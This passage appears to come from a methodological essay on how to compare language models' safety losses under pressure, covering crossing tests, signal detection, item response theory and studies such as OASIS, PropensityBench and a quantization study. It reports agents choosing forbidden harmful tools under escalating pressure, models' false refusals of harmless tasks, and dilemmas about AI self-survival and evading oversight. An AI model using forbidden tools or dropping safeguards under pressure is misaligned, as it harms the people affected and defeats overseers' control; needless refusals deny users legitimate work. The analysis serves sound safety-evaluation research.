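Most OASIS pairs don't cross. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, five cross in the greedy run, and the same five plus two more cross in the random run. In one of the clearest crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro starts the greedy run 15 points above DeepSeek-V3.1, which changed least on every measure, and ends 17 points below it. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking lost almost the same amount of log-odds and very different numbers of points, and they don't cross in either run, so we can't tell from the refusal rates alone which is more brittle.

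The test assumes that one underlying quantity governs the safety rate and that the curve linking them is the same for both models in both conditions. Failed attempts that look like refusals could break this assumption. In the random run, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 214 tasks when it chose its own tools. If 50 of those refusals were failed attempts to comply, Flash would only have tied with Pro. Flash's refusals of harmless tasks give little sign of this, because they didn't increase when it chose its own tools. It refused 8 of the 60 harmless tasks when it chose tools and 9 when the simulation supplied them.

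### How much pressure a model withstands

The horizontal method can also be used to compare language models by how much pressure each one needs before its safety falls to a given level. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) provides data for this comparison. The benchmark gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions forbid because of its harmful consequences. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as tighter deadlines or larger financial losses, from increasingly senior people. The test ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through all 12 messages.

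Sehwag and colleagues summarise each model's "Resilience" as the average level at which it failed. This average excludes the scenarios in which the model withstood every level, which are the strongest evidence of resistance. GPT-4o therefore scores as much more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4 (5.8 against 1.8), although it failed in 46.1% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in only 12.2%.

The published tables also give the share of each model's failures that had occurred by each level. Multiplying those shares by the model's overall failure rate gives approximate failure curves, shown here for five of the twelve models.

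| Model | No pressure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 30.9% | 51.1% | 63.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 28.0% | 37.6% | 42.7% | 49.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.3% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 63.8% | 68.0% |

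Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 all start with a failure rate of about 4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash passes 30% at level 1, GPT-4o passes it at level 7, and Claude Sonnet 4 never does. GPT-4o fails more often by level 1 than Claude Sonnet 4 does by level 12, although the Resilience scores suggest the opposite. These comparisons need no assumption about how failure rates relate to an underlying tendency. They also don't require equal steps between pressure levels, only that level 7 applies more pressure than level 1.

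Models with different baselines are harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% in three levels. Llama 3.1 70B took about ten levels to cover the same range, passing 35.3% between levels 1 and 2 and reaching 55.4% only at level 12. Gemini is much more brittle by this measure, but Llama is more brittle by absolute drop in safety, because its failure rate rose by 44 points over the whole test and Gemini's rose by 33.

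Comparing three levels with ten makes sense only if the levels are about equally far apart, but Sehwag and colleagues designed them only to increase. Each message combines five components, and the sender's rank changes at some levels. On average, 23% of a model's failures came at the first message, 10% at the second and no more than 7% at any later one. Going from no pressure to some may be a larger step than any that follows. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash covered the range in the three largest steps, while Llama covered most of it in smaller ones. Alternatively, the scenarios left at later levels may be the ones a model is most inclined to handle safely.

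Two models at the same level can have different conversation histories. The agent keeps the full history, so a later level also means more failed attempts with the safe tool. An agent that gives up on the task goes straight to the next message, while one that persists can take up to 12 turns at each level.

Rescaling the pressure levels can remove a horizontal difference, just as rescaling safety rates can remove a vertical one. If two failure curves don't cross, the model with the higher baseline failure rate reaches both ends of any shared range of failure rates at lower pressure. Some spacing of the pressure levels will then make the increase in pressure needed to cross that range equal for both models. Horizontal comparison therefore replaces an assumption about safety rates with one about pressure. This is an improvement when pressure has natural units, such as the number of fine-tuning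 examples, but it still assumes that the hundredth example matters as much as the first.

PropensityBench also contains a crossing, based on far more data than the one in OASIS. In a second version of the test, Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept their functions and the warnings. The failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and that of o3-mini from 33.2% to 50.8%. The scores come from 5,874 tasks and varied by half a point or less between runs. Because o4-mini went from clearly safer than o3-mini to clearly less safe, the renaming weakened its safety more on any order-preserving scale.

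### Differences without a crossing

Counting only differences where the models' lines cross would discard many real ones. Suppose one model falls from 99% to 98% and another from 97% to 40%. The lines don't cross, so some scale makes the losses equal, but it has to treat the one point between 98% and 99% as equal to the 57 points between 40% and 97%. Even in log-odds, which greatly stretch differences near 100%, the second model's loss is more than five times as large. The more a scale has to distort the percentages to remove a difference, the weaker the case for using that scale tends to be.

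Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to removable differences as statements about the observed scores. An operator can report that a pressure caused 15 extra unsafe responses per hundred from one model and 8 from another. The problem arises when the operator infers from this that the first model's safety training is less durable. For that inference, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest checking whether the result holds on several plausible scales, or matching the groups so that they start with the same score.

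Matching baselines can introduce other differences. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, point out that equalising people's initial performance can mean giving some of them longer exposure to the material, so that the groups' memories differ in age. A tester who gives two models different prompts to equalise their baselines would likewise change more than the baselines.

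Knowing something about the curve's shape can also be enough to interpret a non-crossing difference. Loftus showed that if the curve flattens as the probability rises, equal drops in probability mean a larger underlying loss for the group that started higher. On such a curve, a safer model that loses at least as many points as a less safe one has lost more of the underlying tendency. In the greedy OASIS run, GPT-5-mini fell 19 points from 95.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 15 points from 73.1%. If the curve flattens throughout that range, as the logistic curve does above 50%, GPT-5-mini lost more. Their relative losses were almost equal, because measuring losses by ln s implies a curve that gets steeper as the safety rate rises. When the safer model loses fewer points, knowing that the curve flattens isn't enough to tell which model lost more.

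Testing three or more models under three or more conditions can reveal a difference in degradation that no change of scale can remove, even if no lines cross. The safety rates below are adapted from an example by Loftus.

| Model | No pressure | Mild pressure | Severe pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| P | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Suppose that, on some order-preserving scale, each pressure lowered every model's score by the same amount. R under mild pressure is safer than Q under none (70% against 65%), so R's starting advantage over Q must exceed the drop from mild pressure. Q under severe pressure is safer than P under mild pressure (45% against 35%), so Q's starting advantage over P must exceed the extra drop from severe pressure. R's starting advantage over P must then exceed the full drop from severe pressure, which would make R under severe pressure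 safer than P under none. But R scores 50% under severe pressure, and P scores 55% under none. Therefore, no order-preserving scale can make each pressure equally damaging to all three models, although this test doesn't show which model is the exception.

If researchers know the exact curve, they can convert each safety rate to the underlying quantity and compare the losses directly, whether or not the lines cross. Rohrer and Arslan observe in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that psychological theories often predict interactions without giving the details needed to test them. A claim that safer models are more brittle is similarly incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Log-odds and relative loss can each serve as that scale because each follows from an account of how the pressure works, but the account needs its own evidence and supports conclusions only about the quantity it describes.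 For example, two models could lose the same log-odds of refusing while the pressure changed the internal activity behind those refusals by very different amounts.

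## Is the loss specific to safety, or part of a general change?

Even if one model lost more refusals than another on every scale, the refusal rates don't show what kind of change caused the loss. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or more likely to comply with requests of every kind. The pressure may also have made it worse at most things, including behaving safely. To distinguish these explanations, a tester also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it does on tasks unrelated to safety.

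### Refusing less of everything

A model that refused every request would score 100% on a benchmark containing only harmful prompts. Research on lie detection has a milder version of this problem. If most of the messages in a test are true, someone who tends to believe people will get more than half of them right even if they can't spot lies. *Deceptively simple* explains that percentage correct therefore mixes the ability to discriminate with a general tendency to give one answer. Separating the two in safety testing also requires the rate of false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

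Signal detection theory uses the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests to separate a model's ability to tell the two apart from its general tendency to refuse. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, centred higher, for harmful ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, written d′. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* uses d′ to measure how well people distinguish true information from misinformation.

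Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the harmless curve is centred on 0, the harmful curve on d′ and the threshold is t, then

z(false refusals) = −t

z(harmful refusals) = d′ − t

d′ = z(harmful refusals) − z(false refusals).

Raising the refusal threshold lowers both z values by the same amount, so d′ doesn't change. A model that starts refusing fewer requests of every kind can therefore refuse far fewer harmful ones without becoming any worse at telling them from harmless ones.

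The 60 harmless tasks in OASIS make this calculation possible. The table uses the refusal rates that Ma and colleagues published for greedy decoding. Because z has no finite value at 0%, the table leaves out Qwen3-235B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused no harmless tasks when the simulation supplied the tool.

| Model | False refusals, tool supplied | False refusals, agent chooses | d′, tool supplied | d′, agent chooses |
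|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0% | 10.0% | 2.05 | 1.99 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 8.3% | 2.27 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 15.0% | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 1.7% | 2.42 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 19.0% | 1.13 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.66 | 1.52 |

GPT-5-mini's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 95.2% to 76.0%, but its false refusals also fell and its sensitivity barely changed, so nearly all of its loss seems to come from a higher threshold for refusing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's log-odds of refusing harmful tasks fell by almost the same amount, but its false refusals didn't change, so its estimated sensitivity fell by more than 1.1.

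If only the threshold has moved for GPT-5-mini, an operator could in principle restore its old refusal rate by instructing it to be more cautious, and false refusals would return to their old rate too. If Qwen3-235B-Thinking's sensitivity really fell to 1.52, restoring its old refusal rate of 70.1% would mean refusing about 16% of harmless tasks, compared with 1.7% before.

These estimates are rough because there were only 60 harmless tasks. GPT-5-mini's false refusals fell from 21 tasks to 6, and its final d′ would have been 2.35 with 3 false refusals or 1.74 with 9. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for its change in d′ runs from a loss of about 0.7 to a gain of about 0.5. When Ma and colleagues added randomness to the models' choices, GPT-5-mini's d′ was again almost unchanged, at 2.03 in one condition and 2.06 in the other, but that run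 used the same tasks.

The evidence that Qwen3-235B-Thinking lost sensitivity is weaker than the table suggests, because it refused just one harmless task in each condition. A change in threshold alone would have lowered its false refusal rate from 1.7% to about 0.05%. In a test of 60 tasks, that means going from one expected false refusal to almost none. In the random run, the model refused one harmless task when the simulation supplied the tool and none when the model chose its own. This is a floor effect: when false refusals are already near 0%, a change in threshold is hard to distinguish from a loss of sensitivity.

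When Qwen3-32B chose its own tools, its d′ was negative, meaning that it refused a larger share of harmless tasks than of harmful ones. Failed attempts that looked like refusals are a more likely explanation than a preference for harmful tasks, and they would raise both refusal rates.

### When the measure of sensitivity is wrong

Replacing refusal rates with d′ also replaces one assumption about scale with another. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless requests. If the harmful curve has a standard deviation of s instead of 1, and its centre is a distance m from the harmless one, then

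z(harmful refusals) − z(false refusals) = m/s + t(1 − 1/s).

Unless s is 1, this depends on the threshold t, so a change in a model's threshold alone will look like a change in its sensitivity.

*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs in simulated memory experiments. Two conditions had the same true sensitivity but different thresholds, so any difference in sensitivity that a test detected was false. For three common measures (d′, A′, and the hit rate minus the false alarm rate), the false-positive rate rose as the experiments grew, in some cases to 100%, because more data made a small bias statistically significant. The rate for dₐ, which allows for unequal spread, stayed at the intended 5% when the evidence followed bell curves. In a comparison of two language models, the same bias would create a false difference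 in brittleness if the pressure moved one model's threshold more than the other's.

GPT-5-mini's result depends somewhat on this choice. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless tasks grew from 60 to 66 percentage points, so by simple subtraction it became better at telling the two apart. Its dₐ fell by 0.27 if the evidence varies 1.25 times as much for harmful tasks as for harmless ones, but rose by 0.14 if it varies 0.8 times as much. To estimate this ratio, a tester needs refusal rates at several thresholds, and might get them by using system prompts that range from permissive to strict.

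### What schizophrenia researchers learned about weaker groups

False refusals can't show whether a pressure has made a model worse at everything. Psychologists faced a similar question when studying thinking in schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia did worse than healthy people on almost every kind of test, so researchers looked for tests where the gap was especially large and took that as a sign of a specific deficit in whatever the test measured.

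Loren and Jean Chapman argued in 1973 that a general weakness could produce the same pattern. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), they recall being puzzled by contradictory findings in the field and beginning to suspect some of their own. A generally weaker group differs most from healthy people on the tests with the greatest reliability and variance, which tend to consist of medium-difficulty items. The Chapmans concluded that a "surprisingly large number" of published findings were artifacts of this principle.

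The property that matters is a test's discriminating power, meaning how well its scores reflect true differences between the people who take it. Suppose a single general ability θ determines performance on three tests, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply it responds to ability. The stronger group has an ability of 0.5 and the weaker group −0.5.

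| Test | a | b | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, sharp | 2 | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| Medium difficulty, blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 |
| Very easy, sharp | 2 | −3 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

The weaker group has the same general deficit on every test. A researcher who used the sharp medium test to measure memory and the blunt one to measure attention would find a gap almost four times as large in memory, although neither skill is specifically impaired. Difficulty alone doesn't determine the gap, since the two tests are equally hard on average.

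The Chapmans proposed comparing tests matched on reliability and difficulty. Researchers can match the tests using only healthy people, so that any specific deficit in patients doesn't affect the matching. If patients then show a larger deficit on one test, it is harder to attribute that to differences between the tests.

Matching tests also has problems. Researchers need an observable quantity to match on, and one proposal was true score variance, the part of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error. In simulations, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) found that true score variance explained only about 10% of the variation it was meant to predict, so tests matched on it can still differ greatly in discriminating power. Matching can also change what a test measures, because researchers may have to discard its most typical items to reach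 the right difficulty. And two tests that match among healthy people may not match among patients, whose ability is lower.

Very easy tests are a particular problem. In the N-back memory task, people watch a sequence and respond when an item matches the one shown N steps earlier. Most versions are too easy for healthy people, so the task measures patients more precisely than healthy controls. In one simulation, tests made up mainly of the easy one-step and two-step versions were unreliable and shrank the measured difference between groups by as much as half. A test that is too hard has a floor effect instead.

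Later evidence supported the Chapmans' suspicion without ruling out specific deficits. *General and specific cognitive deficits in schizophrenia* analysed 17 test scores from 148 patients and 157 controls, using a model with one general ability and six narrower ones. About 64% of the variation linked to the diagnosis was mediated by general ability. Smaller direct effects remained for verbal memory (14%) and processing speed (9%).

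The Chapmans noted that the problem arises wherever accuracy differs between groups or conditions, as it does when a language model's accuracy falls under pressure. If the model loses 20 points on a safety test and 5 on a general one, the pressure may have damaged safety in particular, or the safety test may be more sensitive to general damage.

### Do models cling to safe answers more than to other answers?

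*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* claims to have found a weakness specific to safety. It gave 12 models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each one with an added "situational update" that changed the right answer. For example, leaving an unfamiliar computer process alone may be the cautious choice until an update reveals that the process is encrypting the company's files. The safety questions were 351 dilemmas about an AI's own survival, conflicts over resources, and evasion of human oversight. The controls were 100 questions about social situations from Social IQa and 100 general questions from CommonsenseQA.

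A model counted as brittle on a question if it first chose the right answer and then kept that answer after the update made it wrong. The average brittleness rate was 32.4% on the safety questions and 15.1% on the controls, and all 12 models had a higher rate on safety. The paper concludes that models don't have a general difficulty with changing contexts, because they adapt well when the subject is common sense.

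Averages across the 12 models show how well the question sets match.

| Questions | Options | Correct before update | Correct after update | Kept outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety dilemmas | 4 | 87.2% | 68.3% | 32.4% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 77.7% | 83.7% | 19.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 11.0% |

The number of options doesn't explain the gap. A model that guessed at random after the update would pick the outdated answer 25% of the time with four options, and an average of 27% across the two controls. Differences in the original questions don't explain it either, since models began with almost the same accuracy on the safety dilemmas as on CommonsenseQA.

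The updates are a more serious concern. On both controls, models did better after the update than before it, so the update made the questions easier. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the updates, but its instructions required each control update to support one new answer unambiguously, while the safety updates could, according to the paper, leave some ethical ambiguity. This difference would tend to produce the gap that the study found, because an easier update gives a model less reason to keep its old answer. The paper argues the opposite, that the difference should have made brittleness higher on the controls because unambiguous updates are easier to follow.

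Average accuracy fell on the safety questions and rose on the controls, so no change of scale can remove the contrast. But this reasoning assumes that the same curve links ability to score on both sets of questions, and the curves can differ. For example, a model that generally has moderate difficulty using new information might follow nearly all the clear updates and miss many of the ambiguous ones.

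The models also differ less on the controls, where brittleness rates range from 8% to 22%, compared with 16% to 78% on safety. By a rough estimate, luck in the choice of questions accounts for about two-fifths of the variation between models on the controls, but only about 2% on safety. The larger deficit is therefore on the more reliable test, which is the situation the Chapmans warned about. Part of the weakness also seems to be general, because models that kept more outdated answers on the controls tended to keep more on safety, with a correlation of 0.65, or 0.52 without the extreme case of Llama-3.1-8B.

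Counting only questions that a model first answered correctly leaves out those it never understood, and a low baseline doesn't reduce the share of answers it can lose. But each model is then scored on a different set of questions, and the measure, like a flip count, ignores gains. The controls could therefore show 15% brittleness while accuracy on them rose. Keeping the old answer wasn't specific to safety either, since it accounted for roughly nine in ten of the wrong answers after the update on all three sets.

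Comparing models with each other gives better evidence that the loss is specific to safety, because they all faced the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B were almost equally brittle on the controls (15.5% and 15.4%), but on safety their brittleness was 43.8% and 16.2%. A difference in difficulty between the question sets would affect both models. The match on the controls has a margin of about 8 points either way, which is probably too small to explain the 28-point gap on safety.

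The models' written reasoning also supports a specific effect for Claude. The study classified 121 free-text failures on the safety questions from 11 models. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the update in all of its failures, so most failures did not come from overlooking it. Claude treated the update as false or manipulative in 67% of its 21 failures, compared with 3% of 73 failures by nine other models. Claude never did this on the controls. The paper concedes that some of this may be reasonable caution, since a model trained to resist manipulation can't be sure whether an update is true or planted.

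A second set of safety scenarios suggests that the failure depends heavily on the questions. The team wrote 24 scenarios by hand, in which a sensor or monitor reveals the danger and the choices are concrete actions such as stopping a robot arm. In a two-option version, Llama-3.1-8B kept the outdated action 4.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% on the original safety dilemmas. Claude never kept it, so its score doesn't support the paper's use of these scenarios as evidence that Claude's failures aren't limited to written reports.

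The finding that baseline accuracy is a poor guide to brittleness holds up better. On the resource dilemmas, every model's baseline accuracy was between 91% and 98%, yet brittleness ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 85.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 96.0% to 12.0%. The baselines are too similar for a ceiling or the choice of measure to explain the difference. A model that always picks the cautious option would have high baseline accuracy and then fail nearly every update, which is close to what Llama-3.1-8B did.

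The paper overstates its evidence when it calls brittleness "uncorrelated" with baseline accuracy. Across the 12 models and all the safety questions, the correlation is 0.56, so more accurate models tend to be more brittle. But the correlation drops to 0.20 without Llama-3.1-8B, and the baselines span only about 5 points, so the study can't establish much about whether the two are related.

### Does compression damage refusals more than quality?

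Developers often test whether a compressed model's answers are still good, and may skip safety tests if they are. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and numerical format. The six small models had up to about 7 billion parameters, and the formats included several GGUF levels and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how close a response is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar flagged a combination as a "hidden danger" if quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this rule, including 7 of the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar doesn't report the baseline refusal rates, so the last column shows the smallest fall in log-odds that each percentage-point fall could represent.

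| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals (points) | Smallest possible fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | 2.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 | 0.5 |
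| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 | 0.5 |

For a given drop in the refusal rate, the fall in log-odds is smallest when the rate starts as far above 50% as it ends below it. If the drop is D, written as a fraction, this smallest fall is 2 ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)].

A point of BERTScore and a point of refusal rate measure different things. BERTScore averages a graded similarity. Even unrelated sentences have some similarity, so scores usually fall in a narrow part of the scale, and a drop of 2 points could be substantial. Refusal is all-or-nothing, and a slight change inside the model can turn a refusal into compliance. The same general damage could lower BERTScore by 1 point and the refusal rate by 12. Kadadekar describes the thresholds as practical tolerances and did not formally test whether quality had stayed the same.

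Chance is hard to rule out as an explanation for the smaller falls in the table. The published changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the test used 220 prompts. With two independent samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 9 points at the 95% level. Falls of 12 to 16 points exceed that margin, but not by much, given that the study picked out the largest losses from 45 compressed versions.

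The falls of 55 to 68 points are far larger than chance could explain, and the odds of refusal fell at least twelvefold in each case, whatever the baseline. Quality improved in all three cases, so stretching the BERTScore scale can't turn the result into an equal loss of quality. A developer who checked only BERTScore would have approved models that had lost more than half their refusals. Kadadekar's practical conclusion, that good quality scores can't justify skipping safety tests, doesn't require the two scales to be comparable.

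BERTScore may not reliably show whether compression damages safety more than general ability. Quantization is unlikely to make a model more capable, so a gain of 8 BERTScore points suggests that something else raised the score, perhaps the style or length of the answers. If so, BERTScore could also have missed a real loss of ability. It did detect a loss in the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which also refused less often. The study ran MMLU and ARC as well, two tests of knowledge and reasoning with right-or-wrong scoring. Comparing the safety results with those scores would come closer to what the Chapmans recommended.

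The measured drop in refusals also depends on how refusals are detected. When a language model judged the responses, the largest change in refusals was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, compared with 62 and 68 in the table. Models with larger drops also began their refusals in more varied ways, so a detector that relies on stock phrases might count some reworded refusals as compliance. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses; its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the flagged combinations changed category.

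Two other results that seem to support a difference between quality and safety add little evidence for it. Kadadekar correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures and found that every correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If there were no true relationship, any one pair would still have mixed signs across six models 97% of the time, so mixed signs can't distinguish an unstable relationship from noise.

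The study also found 1.39 times as much compression error in neurons associated with safety as in other neurons. But the safety neurons were those whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and this criterion may favour neurons with large activity and therefore large errors. The ratio was about the same in the flagged combinations as in the rest.

Kadadekar didn't measure false refusals, so the large falls could reflect either a higher threshold for refusing or lost sensitivity. Suppose a model refused 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones before compression, and its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell by 68 points to 22%. If its false refusals also fell almost to zero, its d′ could still be 2.6, and it would have become more compliant without losing its ability to recognise harm. If it still refused 10% of harmless requests, its d′ would have dropped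 from 2.6 to 0.5, and it would barely be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

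## Can a statistical model put safety losses on a common scale?

The crossing test assumes only that a higher safety rate means safer behaviour, so it leaves most comparisons undecided. Researchers can settle more of them by fitting a statistical model, but the results are only as reliable as the model's stronger assumptions about how the safety rates arise.

### Comparing a model with the usual trend

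Image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph, usually become less accurate on photographs from a new source, but the most accurate ones tend to stay ahead. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared classifiers with this trend instead of with their own starting points. From a collection of 204 classifiers, they took those without special robustness training, converted the accuracies to log-odds and fitted a line. For any classifier,

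effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy.

A training technique can score well on this measure just by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported "relative robustness", the technique's direct effect on accuracy under the new conditions. Few classifiers improved on both measures, and none improved a lot on both.

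The same method works for safety rates. In the greedy OASIS run, a line fitted to the eight agents' log-odds has a slope of 0.79, so agents with higher baselines tended to lose more. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking each lost about 1.84 in log-odds, but the line predicts a loss of 1.62 for GPT-5-mini and 1.18 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was therefore more brittle relative to the trend.

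Eight agents are too few to estimate the line precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.35 to 1.23, and if the slope were 1, the two agents would tie again. Random errors in the baselines also flatten the line. Because the measure is relative, a model can fall exactly on the line even when a pressure makes every model much less safe.

The choice of scale matters here too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a straight line explained 98% of the variation between classifiers on two datasets when accuracy was in percentages, and almost 100% when it was in log-odds or on the bell-curve scale z (the probit scale). *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the line explained 99.8% of the variation in log-odds and 99.6% in z on one dataset. These results are good evidence against percentages for these data, but very little evidence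 for log-odds over z.

Near 100%, the choice between log-odds and z can still change which of two losses is larger. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is larger than a fall from 90% to 50% in log-odds (2.31 against 2.20), but smaller in z (0.76 against 1.28). *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) also warns that the good fit in z may be "fortuitous", since other curves fit well too. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), the results on some datasets did not form a straight line even in z.

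*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers an explanation for the straight lines. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the bell curve, then

z(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²).

New photographs have a different mean difficulty μ and spread σ, but each classifier's transformed accuracy z is still a linear function of its skill s. Plotting z on the new photographs against z on the original ones therefore puts the classifiers on a straight line. This means accuracy can fall because the images are harder, even if no classifier's skill has changed. Researchers need results for individual images or prompts to separate skill from difficulty.

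### Latent safety and the difficulty of prompts

Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates how hard each prompt is as well as how safe each model is. In its most common version for language models, a model with latent safety θ responds safely to a prompt with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. This is the logistic curve with a margin of a(θ − b). A model whose latent safety equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely, and discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises as θ increases. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination questions in tests of ability had wrong answer keys or other labelling errors.

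Researchers start with a table of responses that has a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Software then searches for the values of θ, a and b that make those responses most probable, usually with limits on extreme values. The equation depends only on the gap between θ and b, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Researchers often set both by assuming θ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models.

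In the following example, a pressure lowers the latent safety of two hypothetical models by 2, from 5 to 3 for model C and from 2 to 0 for model D. Every prompt has a discrimination of 1.

| Prompt | Difficulty | C's safety rate | C's drop (points) | D's safety rate | D's drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 99.8% → 98.2% | 1.6 | 95.3% → 73.1% | 22.2 |
| Medium | 1 | 98.2% → 88.1% | 10.1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 46.2 |
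| Hard | 4 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 46.2 | 11.9% → 1.8% | 10.1 |
| Average | | 90.4% → 71.1% | 19.3 | 60.1% → 33.9% | 26.2 |

The pressure affects both models equally, but D looks far more brittle on the easy prompt and C looks far more brittle on the hard one. On the average of all three prompts, D looks somewhat more brittle. Converting the averages to log-odds still gives unequal drops, 1.34 for C and 1.08 for D. The drops are equal, at 2 for both models, only when the log-odds are calculated separately for each prompt.

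*Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* (Embretson, 1996) showed that this is a general problem with total scores. When two groups changed equally on the latent scale, their total scores often changed unequally. When the groups changed by different amounts on the latent scale, total scores underestimated the difference. The difficulty of the test determined the size and direction of the error.

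Separating difficulty from safety helps only if some prompts are hard enough for the safest models to fail. How precisely a prompt measures θ depends on its Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. At C's baseline, the hard prompt provides about 80 times as much information as the easy one. A test of 100 easy prompts would estimate C's latent safety with a standard error of about 2.0, as large as the loss being measured, compared with 0.23 for 100 hard prompts. Under pressure, easier prompts become the most informative, so a test of brittleness needs prompts with a wide range of difficulty.

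*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 attack prompts. Of 77 models, 67 had safety rates above 95%, but their estimated latent safety ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. However, a 99.9% safety rate on this benchmark means one failure, so differences at the top of the range depend on very few responses.

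Ranking the models by latent safety also gave almost the same order as ranking them by safety rate, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks in the study. This is expected, because if all prompts have equal discrimination and every model answers all of them, the estimate of θ depends only on how many responses were safe. In that case, fitting the equation changes the spacing between models but not their order, and the spacing comes from the assumed curve.

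A perfect score is a more serious problem, because the estimate of θ from the responses alone would be infinite. Researchers avoid this with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any responses. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts at baseline and 50 under pressure, and every prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. With a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated loss is 3.4. With the same responses and a standard deviation of 2, it is 4.5, so the increase comes entirely from the prior.

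### Safety in ten languages

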